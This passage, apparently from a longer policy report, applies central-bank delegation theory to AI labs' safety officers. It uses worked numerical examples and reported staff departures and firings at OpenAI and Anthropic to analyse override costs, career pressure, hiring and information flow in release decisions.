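A lab's framework is a little like the seller's orders, but nobody can write one precise enough to settle every argument about whether a new kind of model has crossed a threshold. So the lab needs something closer to the insurance company, a safety officer who can use judgement and has more reason than the leaders to refuse. Economists call handing a decision to someone with different aims "delegation".

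### The conservative central banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) applied the idea to central banks. Suppose society's loss each year is π² + λ(y - y*)², where π is inflation, y is output, y* is the output society would like, and λ measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation. Output equals its normal level ȳ plus unexpected inflation, so y = ȳ + (π - πᵉ), where πᵉ is the inflation people expected.

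As in Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that shares society's aims is tempted to surprise people with inflation, and it raises inflation until π = λ(y* - y). People expect this, so output stays at its normal level, ȳ, and expected inflation settles at λ(y* - ȳ). If λ is 1 and the gap between desired and normal output is 4, inflation is 4% and society gains nothing from it. A banker who cares a quarter as much about output (λ = 0.25) brings inflation down to 1%, because people know this banker has less interest in surprising them.

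The drawback is that a conservative banker responds poorly to unexpected shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 2 after people have formed their expectations. With λ = 1, the bank splits the damage, so inflation rises by one point and output falls by 1. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by only 0.4 points, and output falls by 1.6, which is too much by society's standards. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker slightly more conservative than society lowers inflation while barely worsening the response to shocks, but as the banker becomes more extreme, the poor responses to shocks start to matter more than the remaining inflation.

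The terms translate to a lab roughly as follows.

| In Rogoff's model | In a lab |
|---|---|
| Inflation, π | How far the lab goes in shipping models it had promised to hold back |
| Expected inflation, πᵉ | How far outsiders expect it to go |
| Output above normal, y - ȳ | What the lab gains by going further than outsiders expected |
| The gap, y* - ȳ | How much more the lab wants than it can get by keeping its word, which grows with competitive pressure |
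| The weight on output, λ | How much the decision-maker cares about the lab's commercial position relative to harm |
| A banker with a smaller λ | A cautious safety officer |
| A shock | News that arrives after the promise, such as evidence that a test exaggerates the danger |

The analogy is weak in one respect. In Rogoff's model, the inflation that people expect is pure waste, so a government gives up nothing by eliminating it. But a lab that ships a dangerous AI model wins customers whether or not outsiders expected it to ship. A lab that appoints a cautious officer gives up those customers, and it does so only because outsiders' trust is worth more.

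In the worked example, shipping with the rival ahead gains the lab g = 100, at an expected loss of h = 40 from harm and R = 20 in reputation. The leaders would ship. Suppose the officer gives the harm w times the weight the leaders give it. The officer then refuses whenever g is below 40w + 20. At w = 3, that limit is 3 × 40 + 20 = 140, so the officer refuses, as they would at any w above 2.

An officer with w = 3 isn't especially cautious by other people's standards. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 40 to the lab and 200 to people outside it. Someone who counted both losses in full would act like an officer with w = 6.

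The lab can also pick an officer who is too cautious. Suppose new tests show that the model is only a quarter as dangerous as it first seemed. The lab's expected loss falls to 10 and the outsiders' to 50. Shipping still gains 100, which is more than the sum of those losses and the 20 in reputation. An officer with w = 3 or w = 6 would now approve the release, but one with w = 10 would refuse it, since 10 × 10 + 20 = 120, which exceeds the gain of 100. The refusal would delay a release that was worth making even to someone who counted outsiders' losses in full.

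If the model might win the whole market, with g at 1,000 and h at 40, only an officer with w above 24.5 would still refuse. That officer would also refuse nearly everything else that came near a threshold.

### Moving the problem somewhere else

The leaders can still overrule the officer. They would gain 100 - 40 - 20 = 40, the same as if they had broken the promise themselves. The override cost, k, is what they lose by overruling or removing the officer, on top of the R they lose by breaking the promise. The officer's refusal stands only if k is at least 40 or, more generally, only if g is no more than 60 + k.

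This limits the effect of the officer's caution. An officer with w = 3 refuses anything up to 140, but if k is 40, the leaders will overrule every refusal above 100. For all of the officer's refusals to stand, k would have to be 80. *The Trade Off Between Central Bank Independence and Conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1996) uses separate parameters for a central banker's independence and conservativeness. Labs would be easier to judge if outsiders also assessed an officer's independence and caution separately, because a lab could appoint the most cautious person in the field and still release whatever it liked.

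McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, made this objection to contracts between governments and central banks. A government that wants to break its promise about inflation will also want to change the banker's contract, so such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. Similarly, a lab that can attach a penalty of 40 to overruling an officer could attach the same penalty to breaking the promise itself, and would not need to pay an officer.

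McCallum's second complaint was that economists shouldn't assume a central bank will fall into the trap. A bank that understands that surprises don't work on average can stop attempting them. Lab leaders can understand their own trap too, and some may keep their promises for that reason. But this is harder for them than for McCallum's central bank, because shipping would actually win them customers.

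Jensen (1997) modeled the objection about contracts in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will face for inflation. People then form expectations and set wages. After that, the government may change the penalty, but doing so causes it a loss that rises with the square of the change.

Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out Jensen's formulas. As an example, suppose output and inflation matter equally, a point of surprise inflation raises output by a point, and changing the penalty by a point is as great a loss to the government as a point of inflation. The government then announces a penalty 20% bigger than the one that would end the inflation, and cuts it by a third once wages are set. Everyone expects the cut, and inflation ends up at a fifth of what it would have been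 without delegation. Delegation therefore helps, but it removes the problem completely only if the loss from changing the penalty is infinite.

Jensen also finds that delegation can make zero inflation harder to sustain. With the same numbers but no delegation, the threat of one period of distrust keeps inflation at zero if the government values the next period at least half as much as the current one. With delegation, the government has to value it at least five sixths as much. After a breach, the delegated system still holds inflation to a fifth of the old level, so distrust is less painful and deters less. Similarly, if everyone knows that a lab's officer would keep it to a decent standard even after a scandal, the lab has less to fear from the scandal. An officer may therefore make the worst behaviour less likely but perfect behaviour harder to sustain.

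The usual reply to McCallum is that undoing an appointment is slower and more visible than undoing a decision. According to Rotondi, Alesina argued in 1995 that a government finds it harder to dismiss a conservative central banker than to go back on an announcement. Persson and Tabellini added in 1997 that changing the institution needs to be difficult only for as long as existing wage contracts last. Giordani and Spagnolo explained in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that this difficulty might come from political institutions, which can slow down renegotiation of the banker's terms, make it less rewarding, or prevent it.

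The argument about timing could apply well to labs. In the hypothetical case with a launch three weeks away, the staff want two more months for tests, so the officer needs protection for about that long. A lab can overrule a recommendation with one email, but replacing a named officer may take a board meeting, a public announcement and a search for a successor, and by then the tests might be finished.

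But this helps only if the leaders have to remove the officer to get their way. At OpenAI they don't, because its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic they might have to, if its 2025 policy required both signatures. The number of people who must agree also matters. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) cites work by Moser and by Keefer and Stasavage in which delegation strengthens a commitment when the parties with a veto have different aims. A lab lacks that protection if its chief executive can replace the officer without anyone else's agreement.

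Visibility may matter even more than speed. Rotondi describes models by al-Nowaihi and Levine and by Herrendorf in which people can't fully monitor what the policymaker does but can see the terms on which it delegates. Delegation then helps because it moves the commitment problem to where people can see a breach. A lab's situation is similar, since outsiders usually miss a dispute about a threshold but find out when a senior person leaves.

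Jensen objected that transparency, not delegation, makes the commitment credible in these models. Obstfeld and Rogoff pointed out that a government could secretly compensate the central banker for allowing inflation. Similarly, a lab could pay an officer well to leave quietly, or keep the officer and reinterpret the test. I think Jensen's logic is right, but it's a weak argument against appointing officers if an officer's departure is easier to see than a reinterpreted test.

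Rotondi's own reply to Jensen relies on the central banker's reputation. In his model, the banker announces an inflation target and intends to keep it whatever the government does. The government gains from changing the banker's terms only if the banker gives in and creates surprise inflation. Otherwise, it bears the cost of the change and gains nothing. Rotondi found that a moderate cost was then enough, with less than half the weight the government puts on inflation.

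An officer who cares about their reputation could have a similar effect, since cutting their bonus would achieve nothing if they still refused to approve a release. However, the government in Rotondi's model can't set inflation itself, while a lab's leaders can usually approve the release themselves. If they do, the officer's reputation affects only how bad the decision looks.

### What an officer can do that a rule can't

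Perino gives what seems to be the best answer to why the lab shouldn't attach the penalty directly to the promise. In his model, a government wants a firm to take on a project, so it promises to pay when the work is done, but afterwards it would rather not pay. It can make the promise credible by writing it into law, which costs c, and undoing the law costs c again. Perino grants McCallum's premise by assuming that handing the payment decision to an official also costs c to undo.

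If the best payment is known in advance, McCallum is right and the official adds nothing. But if the government learns the project's value only after the work is done, the official can pay less for a project that turns out to be worth little. The law can't do that, because nobody could write all the possibilities into it. Delegation makes being bound less wasteful, so the government chooses a higher c, although the promise is no harder to break for a given c.

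The same thing happens in the lab's numbers. Suppose one alarm in five is false, so the model crosses the threshold but shipping it would do no harm. A lab with no promise ships after every false alarm and averages 37 a round. A lab with a rigid promise always pauses and averages 50. If the lab has an officer who can recognise false alarms, and outsiders trust the officer to do it, the lab also gains an average of 13 from shipping when it is safe, which brings its average to 63. Being bound is then worth 26 more than having no promise, compared with 13 more under the rigid promise, so the lab would pay up to twice as much to set up a binding arrangement.

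This makes the officer's expertise part of the commitment. An officer who only reports whether the score is above the line is no better than the rule. It also means a lab that wants a credible officer should be willing to accept a larger penalty for overruling them than for breaking an ordinary promise. If a lab praises its officer's judgement but leaves k near zero, it keeps its flexibility without accepting the penalty that would make its commitment credible.

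Sometimes an adviser is enough. In *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government*, Ludema and Olofsgård (2008) compared handing over authority with asking a carefully chosen agent for advice. They found that a government can do just as well with advice if the time inconsistency isn't too severe, and may do better with advice when it is unsure which policy is best. This gives some support to relying on advisory bodies like OpenAI's for ordinary releases, but much less when a rival is ahead, because the time inconsistency is worst then.

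An officer could also keep a lab's promise in force through a change of leadership. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "type shift" problem, in which a promise that would be believable if the decision-makers' aims stayed the same can fail because people leave or change their minds. Labs have this problem too. A long-serving officer would reduce it, provided that a new chief executive can't replace the officer.

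### Should the leaders be able to overrule at all?

Making k as high as possible, so that the officer has an absolute veto, can be a mistake, as Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints a conservative banker but can overrule the banker at a fixed cost. In normal times the government doesn't intervene, and the banker sets policy freely. When an extreme shock arrives, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government does best when the cost is above zero but finite, because it then gets low inflation in most years and a sensible response in a crisis.

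If the officer again has w = 10 and k is 40, the refusal stands when h is 40, because the leaders would gain 40 by shipping, which does not exceed k. When better tests lower h to 10, the leaders would gain 70, so they overrule the officer, or the officer expects this and approves the release with a few conditions. The same k gives the right result both times, whereas an absolute veto would have blocked the second release, which was worth making.

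But k doesn't depend on why the leaders want to ship. If h stays at 40 and a rival's launch raises g to 200, the leaders gain 140 and overrule the officer just as readily. Society benefits when the banker gives way in the extreme cases of Lohmann's model, but in a lab the extreme cases may be the ones in which the promise matters most.

A lab could deal with this by making it easy to overrule the officer when there is new evidence about the danger and hard when there isn't. It could, for example, require its leaders to publish their evidence whenever they overrule the officer. This would do them little harm if the tests really had improved, but a lot if their only reason was the rival. Australia has a similar arrangement for monetary policy, where the government can override the central bank but has to explain itself to Parliament. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence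 in Australia*, discusses a recent failed attempt to abolish the override and doubts that unelected officials should have the last word on decisions that so greatly affect who gains and who loses. That worry is also reasonable for an officer with an absolute veto, though a lab's chief executive isn't elected either.

Lohmann's model also suggests that outsiders may learn very little from a lab's truthful claim that it has always followed its officer's advice. If the officer learns which refusals the leaders would accept and makes only those, the leaders never have to overrule anyone.

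In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), Carl Walsh suggested another way to avoid Rogoff's trade-off. The government hires a banker who shares society's aims, rather than one with unusual values, and charges them a penalty for each point of inflation. In the notation above, the right penalty adds 2fπ to the banker's loss, with f = λ(y* - ȳ), which exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. Average inflation falls to zero, and because the penalty per point is the same in good years and bad, the banker still responds to shocks as society would want.

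For the lab, this would mean an officer who weighs harm as the leaders do (w = 1) but personally loses the equivalent of 40 by approving a model past the threshold. That officer refuses at g = 100 if there is any doubt, and approves readily if h falls to 10. But because the lab writes the contract, it can waive the penalty, so McCallum's objection applies again.

In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1997) found that an inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty. The government sets the bank's target below the best inflation rate by the amount it expects the bank to overshoot. In his simpler case, without lasting swings in output, this works better than Rogoff's banker because it doesn't distort the response to shocks. A lab could similarly set its danger threshold below the point where it thinks the danger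 begins, to allow for the pressure its staff will be under.

How large that margin should be depends on how strong the pressure will be, which is hard to know in advance because a lab can't predict when its rivals will launch. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood studied a central bank whose temptation varies with economic news. They found that a conservative banker is worth having even if the government can also use contracts and targets, as long as those can't remove the varying part of the temptation. A penalty of 40 offsets the temptation when g is 100 but is much too small when g is 200. An officer who cares less than the leaders about market share discounts g in both cases. It therefore probably makes sense for a lab to have both a cautious officer and a threshold with some margin.

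### Authority on loan

All of this is harder inside a company. A government that wants to remove its central banker may have to change a law, and courts can stop it if it doesn't. A safety officer is an employee, and if the chief executive ignores their decision, they usually can't ask a court to enforce it, because the law generally leaves a company's internal disagreements to the company.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing. The subordinate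 then has real authority without formal authority.

Safety staff often have this kind of power. The people who run the hacking tests know things about the model that the chief executive doesn't, and a busy chief executive will accept most of what they recommend. Suppose the leaders look closely at one release in four. The officer in effect decides the other three, provided the officer has done the work. But when a rival launches, the leaders pay more attention. If they now look closely at three releases in four, the officer decides only the fourth. So an officer can have real authority over dozens of minor releases but lose it on the important one.

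The officer may also investigate less, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a subordinate who expects the boss to step in has less reason to investigate. If the burden of investigating rises with the square of the effort, the officer in this example investigates only a third as much once the leaders look at three releases in four. Giving the officer the formal right to decide would restore their motivation, though the leaders would lose some control. Real safety staff have professional pride and may fear a disaster, so the drop would probably be smaller, but spending two months on a report that nobody will act on would still discourage them.

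The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's board-level safety committee. The committee relies on staff reports, so much of the real authority belongs to whoever writes them or decides what goes into them.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy went further in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), arguing that a boss can only lend her subordinates the right to decide, because she can always take it back. She may still keep her word and approve decisions she dislikes, if breaking it would lose her more than she would gain by getting her way once. Their model resembles Barro and Gordon's model of a central bank, except that the audience is the boss's own staff.

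Suppose the officer's continued cooperation is worth 8 a year to the lab's leaders. A trusted officer hears about problems early, writes frank reports, and can attract cautious researchers to work for them. If the leaders overrule the officer, they permanently lose this cooperation, which is worth 8/r today at a discount rate of r. Overruling gives them a one-time gain of 40, so the officer's refusal stands if 8/r is at least 40.

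At r = 10%, the officer's cooperation is worth 80, twice what the leaders would gain by overruling, so they let the refusal stand. At r = 30%, it is worth about 27, and they overrule. The break-even rate is 20%. Leaders who think the race will soon be decided might discount the future at 30% a year, though ordinary businesses rarely do. If they use a rate of 10% and see a 20% chance each year that the race ends and makes the officer's cooperation worthless, their effective rate is about 30%.

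A lab therefore can't set k once and announce it. If k comes only from the officer's cooperation, it falls from 80 to 27 as the leaders start to believe that the end is near, and refusals then stand only up to a g of about 87. Meanwhile, g is probably rising. If the prize were 1,000, the leaders would gain 940 by overruling, and even at 10% the officer's cooperation would have to be worth 94 a year. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty for states, the "power shift" problem. Sums that look very large today could seem trivial to whoever comes out ahead.

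Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found that a boss is less tempted to overturn a decision, and so more likely to keep her word, if she can't see what she loses by letting it stand. A lab's leaders know almost exactly what a delay costs, since they can watch customers leave each day. They know much less about what they would lose if the officer stopped trusting them.

The paper includes one way for a company to give up authority permanently, by moving the decision into a separate company. Among the labs, OpenAI comes closest to this because the committee that can halt a release belongs to the Foundation, though the Foundation's board and the company's board weren't fully separate when the arrangement was set up.

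An officer who stays at the company can withdraw only their own cooperation, and they have to be willing to do it. If the leaders expect the officer to complain for a week and then go back to cooperating, the 8 a year is never at risk, and they lose almost nothing by overruling the officer.

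## What do pay, careers and hiring do to an officer's judgement?

So far the worked example has assumed that the officer, once appointed, judges every model freely. But the leaders choose the officer, set the officer's pay, decide on the officer's next promotion and manage the teams that supply the officer's evidence. These powers can get the leaders the answer they want without an override. The override cost, k, then offers no protection, because the officer has already approved the model.

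### Choosing the officer

A lab can make approval more likely just by hiring a slightly less cautious officer. In the example, an officer who gives harm w times as much weight as the leaders do refuses a release whenever the gain from shipping, g, is below 40w + 20. That limit is 140 at w = 3 and 80 at w = 1.5. When the rival is ahead and g is 100, the officer with w = 1.5 therefore approves a release that one with w = 3 would refuse.

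This officer sometimes stops the leaders from releasing. The leaders alone would ship whenever g is above 60, but at g = 70 the officer refuses, and a k of 10 is enough for the refusal to stand. The lab can then point to an honest record of refusals. Outsiders would struggle to tell this officer from a much more cautious one until a rival pulled ahead.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested whether people choose agents in this way. Over repeated rounds, some participants decided how much money to share with a recipient, and others hired an agent to decide for them. Agents earned more when more people hired them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants didn't have to order an agent to be selfish, because they could switch to a less generous one.

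The sums were small, and participants could change agents far more often than a lab changes its safety officer. A lab might also worry about how a change would look, but less so if few people notice. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the post of head of preparedness in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring, which became public weeks later through his LinkedIn page. OpenAI said Candela had been closely involved in revising its framework and was now working on things that excited him. Obsolete did not report that either man had refused a release, but the two departures weaken the argument that outsiders will notice when a lab changes its officer.

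Leaders can also choose a lenient officer without meaning to. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that humility doesn't come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". If confident people hire other confident people, the officer may care a lot about harm and still underestimate it. An officer with w = 3 who puts the expected loss at 20 instead of 40 refuses only up to 3 × 20 + 20 = 80, the same limit as the officer with w = 1.5.

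Resignations have a similar effect, because each time a cautious person leaves, the lab has a less cautious group from which to pick its next officer. William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years. When the company was drafting its first framework, he and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. Saunders wrote in *Principles for the AGI Race* that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion later left. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among staff known for their safety concerns, including Jan Leike's, though OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight over alleged leaks.

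### What refusing does to a career

Suppose that refusing a release also damages the officer's own career prospects by an amount d, measured in the same units as g. The officer now refuses only if g is below 40w + 20 - d. With w = 3 and g = 100, the officer refuses only if d is below 40.

Leaders who would lose k by overruling the officer can therefore avoid that loss by letting d rise. They can do this without threatening anyone, because the officer may only need to notice that people who delay launches don't get promoted. A more cautious officer is harder to influence: at w = 6, the officer still refuses unless d reaches 160.

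Shares are probably a large part of d. An officer with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a two-month delay cut the share price at the company's stock market listing by 4%. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Paying an officer in shares gives them some reason to prevent an accident, because an accident would reduce the shares' value. But the shares only make the officer care about the lab's own loss of 40, not the 200 that falls on everyone else, so they move w towards 1, the leaders' own weight. If the officer expects to sell soon after the listing, even the lab's later losses matter less to them.

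Bonuses cause a different problem, because rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A lab can easily count the safety reviews its staff finish on time, but not the accidents that slower reviews would have prevented, so a bonus for punctual reviews in effect rewards staff for approving things.

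Holmström and Milgrom found that when a job mixes tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus. They also found that an employer may do well to split the two kinds of task into separate jobs. The second finding counts against having one executive run both research and safety, as OpenAI now does, and against giving the officer's post to someone who also builds the models, as Anthropic did with Jared Kaplan.

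OpenAI once used pay to keep departing staff quiet by making them sign lifelong promises not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, those shares were often most of a person's total pay, and the practice went back to at least 2019. It came to light in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to a journalist.

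Saunders pointed out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group, then pressed them to sign an agreement that stopped them from telling the public or the government why. He also wrote that the company kept these agreements secret from current employees. If so, they can't have done much to discourage refusals, because officers wouldn't have known about them. Their main effect would have been to lower k, since overruling or removing an officer is much less damaging to the leaders if the officer can't talk about it afterwards.

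Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI then began to undo the agreements, though Saunders noted that it did so only after the story came out and people inside and outside the company pressed it. The commentator Gwern, in *OpenAI mojo*, claimed that as of July 2025 the company could still forbid former staff from ever selling their vested shares. If that is right, OpenAI kept a less visible form of the same power over them.

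### Dismissals and what colleagues learn from them

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

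Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the nonprofit METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with that researcher. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

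In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they understood them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said she was told she had been fired for opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

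OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced their statement.

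Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. The three employees it fired had regularly posted about AI safety on X while they worked there. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI fired him about three weeks later, which is consistent with either side's account.

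For current OpenAI employees, d depends on what they believe, and they can't check who is right. If the company is right, someone who follows the rules has nothing to fear. But OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the three say they never got a written explanation, so colleagues have to guess which behaviour was the problem. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people were now afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but they knew the people they were writing about. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

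There is little survey evidence on d. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. That fits the theory, but "AI workers" can include many people who have never worked on safety at a frontier lab.

### What the officer gets to hear

An independent officer with no career worries can still approve a dangerous model if nobody tells them how dangerous it is. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser whose goals differ slightly from their own. In their model, the adviser faces no penalty for lying, and the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says.

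Suppose a model's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A board committee wants safeguards exactly as strong as the danger, so a model at 0.6 should get safeguards of 0.6. The team that built the model knows the danger but wants safeguards 0.1 weaker. If the committee believed whatever number it heard, the team would report 0.1 too little. The committee would expect that and add 0.1 back, so the team would lower its report further, and the committee could no longer learn the exact danger from the number reported.

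The team can still credibly tell the committee something cruder, namely whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The committee responds with safeguards of 0.35 or 0.85, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the team would like safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of 0.7. But the committee now treats a model at 0.1 the same as a model at 0.6. If the team wanted safeguards weaker by a quarter of the scale or more, it couldn't tell the committee anything useful.

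The same problem affects a cautious officer who advises the lab's leaders. The leaders discount the officer's warnings because they know the officer wants more caution than they do. They would learn more from an adviser who thinks like them, so a lab that gives its officer only an advisory role has a reason to appoint someone with a low w, even if nobody there wants to weaken safety. This reason mostly disappears if the officer makes the decision, because the officer then doesn't have to persuade anyone.

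Test results are easier to check than what people say. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) deals with evidence that a supervisor can hide but can't invent. An owner hires the supervisor to watch a worker, who can do the supervisor favours in return for hiding evidence. To prevent this, the owner has to make reporting the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as the favours the worker would offer.

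In a lab, the board committee corresponds to the owner, the officer to the supervisor, and the leaders to the people under supervision. If the officer reports that the model has crossed the threshold and the leaders ship anyway, they gain 40, as before. If the officer withholds the evidence, outsiders see no broken promise, so the leaders avoid the loss of 20 in reputation and gain 60. They could offer the officer favours worth up to 60, and the committee would have to make honest reporting worth at least that much to the officer.

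The favours can be ordinary cooperation. Safety staff need engineers to tell them about problems early and to give them computing time for tests. If an officer keeps embarrassing a team in front of the board, its members will become less helpful. Good relations with engineers give the officer real authority day to day, but they also give the officer a reason to describe a worrying result a little more gently.

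### Who takes the blame

Leaders may want an officer even if they never expect the officer to say no. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied one reason in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In groups of four, one player could split some money equally or favour themselves and a second player at the expense of the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the two disadvantaged players could punish the others.

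When the delegate chose the unequal split, the delegate received most of the punishment. The player who had delegated the choice was punished much less than players who chose the unequal split themselves. People also delegated far more often when they could be punished than when they couldn't.

An officer who shields the leaders from blame can make a lab less careful than it would be with no officer. Without one, the leaders would hold back a release with g = 55, because 55 - 40 - 20 = -5. Suppose the public is more forgiving when an independent-looking officer has signed off, so that R falls from 20 to 10. The leaders now gain from shipping, because 55 - 40 - 10 = 5, and an officer who weighs harm as they do will sign off.

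Blame can also make the officer more careful, because someone who expects to be blamed for a disaster has a good reason to refuse. In the experiment, the delegate did suffer for choosing badly. Whether this outweighs the career damage from refusing depends partly on timing. The officer would feel that damage within weeks, while blame for approving comes only if something goes wrong and people trace it back to that release. The experiment also left no doubt about who had chosen what, whereas after a real accident a lab's leaders and its officer could each say they had relied on the other.

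### What people who leave can tell outsiders

Outsiders can't see this happening inside a lab, so they rely heavily on people who quit. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he still held shares in OpenAI.

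Giving up his Anthropic shares was a costly signal that Coxon was sincere, and it makes it hard to believe that he said all this for money. He could still be wrong. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wasn't one of the safety staff. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He knows the incentives well and his prediction agrees with the theory, but he didn't report seeing an officer give in.

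Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

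Robinson was much closer to the decisions. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI. He wrote that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without taking enough care, and that it depended too much on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared. The blogger thezvi, who agrees with Robinson, observed in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's worries are mostly about ordinary failures and less about human extinction. This makes his criticism harder to dismiss as a disagreement about distant risks.

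OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both in 2026, so Robinson's account can't mean that the company never stops. His main complaint is about culture, which is hard to tie to any one decision. He oversaw 12 safety reports, so he can say whether there was enough time to write them properly, but he is less well placed to say what the chief executive was thinking.

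Some people reveal even less when they leave. Mrinank Sharma, who ran safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't say why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. His statement could describe most workplaces, though a reader who already distrusts labs will take it as a confession about Anthropic.

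People who leave are also unusual, since those who are content tend to stay, but those who stay have their own reasons to speak well of their employer. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented.

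Counting resignations is a poor way to compare labs. Before 2024, OpenAI's former staff said little in public, partly because they stood to lose their shares if they criticised the company. Their silence looked like contentment until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. His testimony was also more useful than most, because other people had the agreement and could check what he said about it. When former employees give only an impression of the culture, outsiders have to decide how much to trust them.

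### Influence from inside

A lab's own staff may still be able to restrain it. Many people join labs because they worry about AI, and some of them would accept a large personal loss before approving something they thought was dangerous. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Kokotajlo gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer. Such people may resemble the officer with w = 6, who gives way only when d reaches 160.

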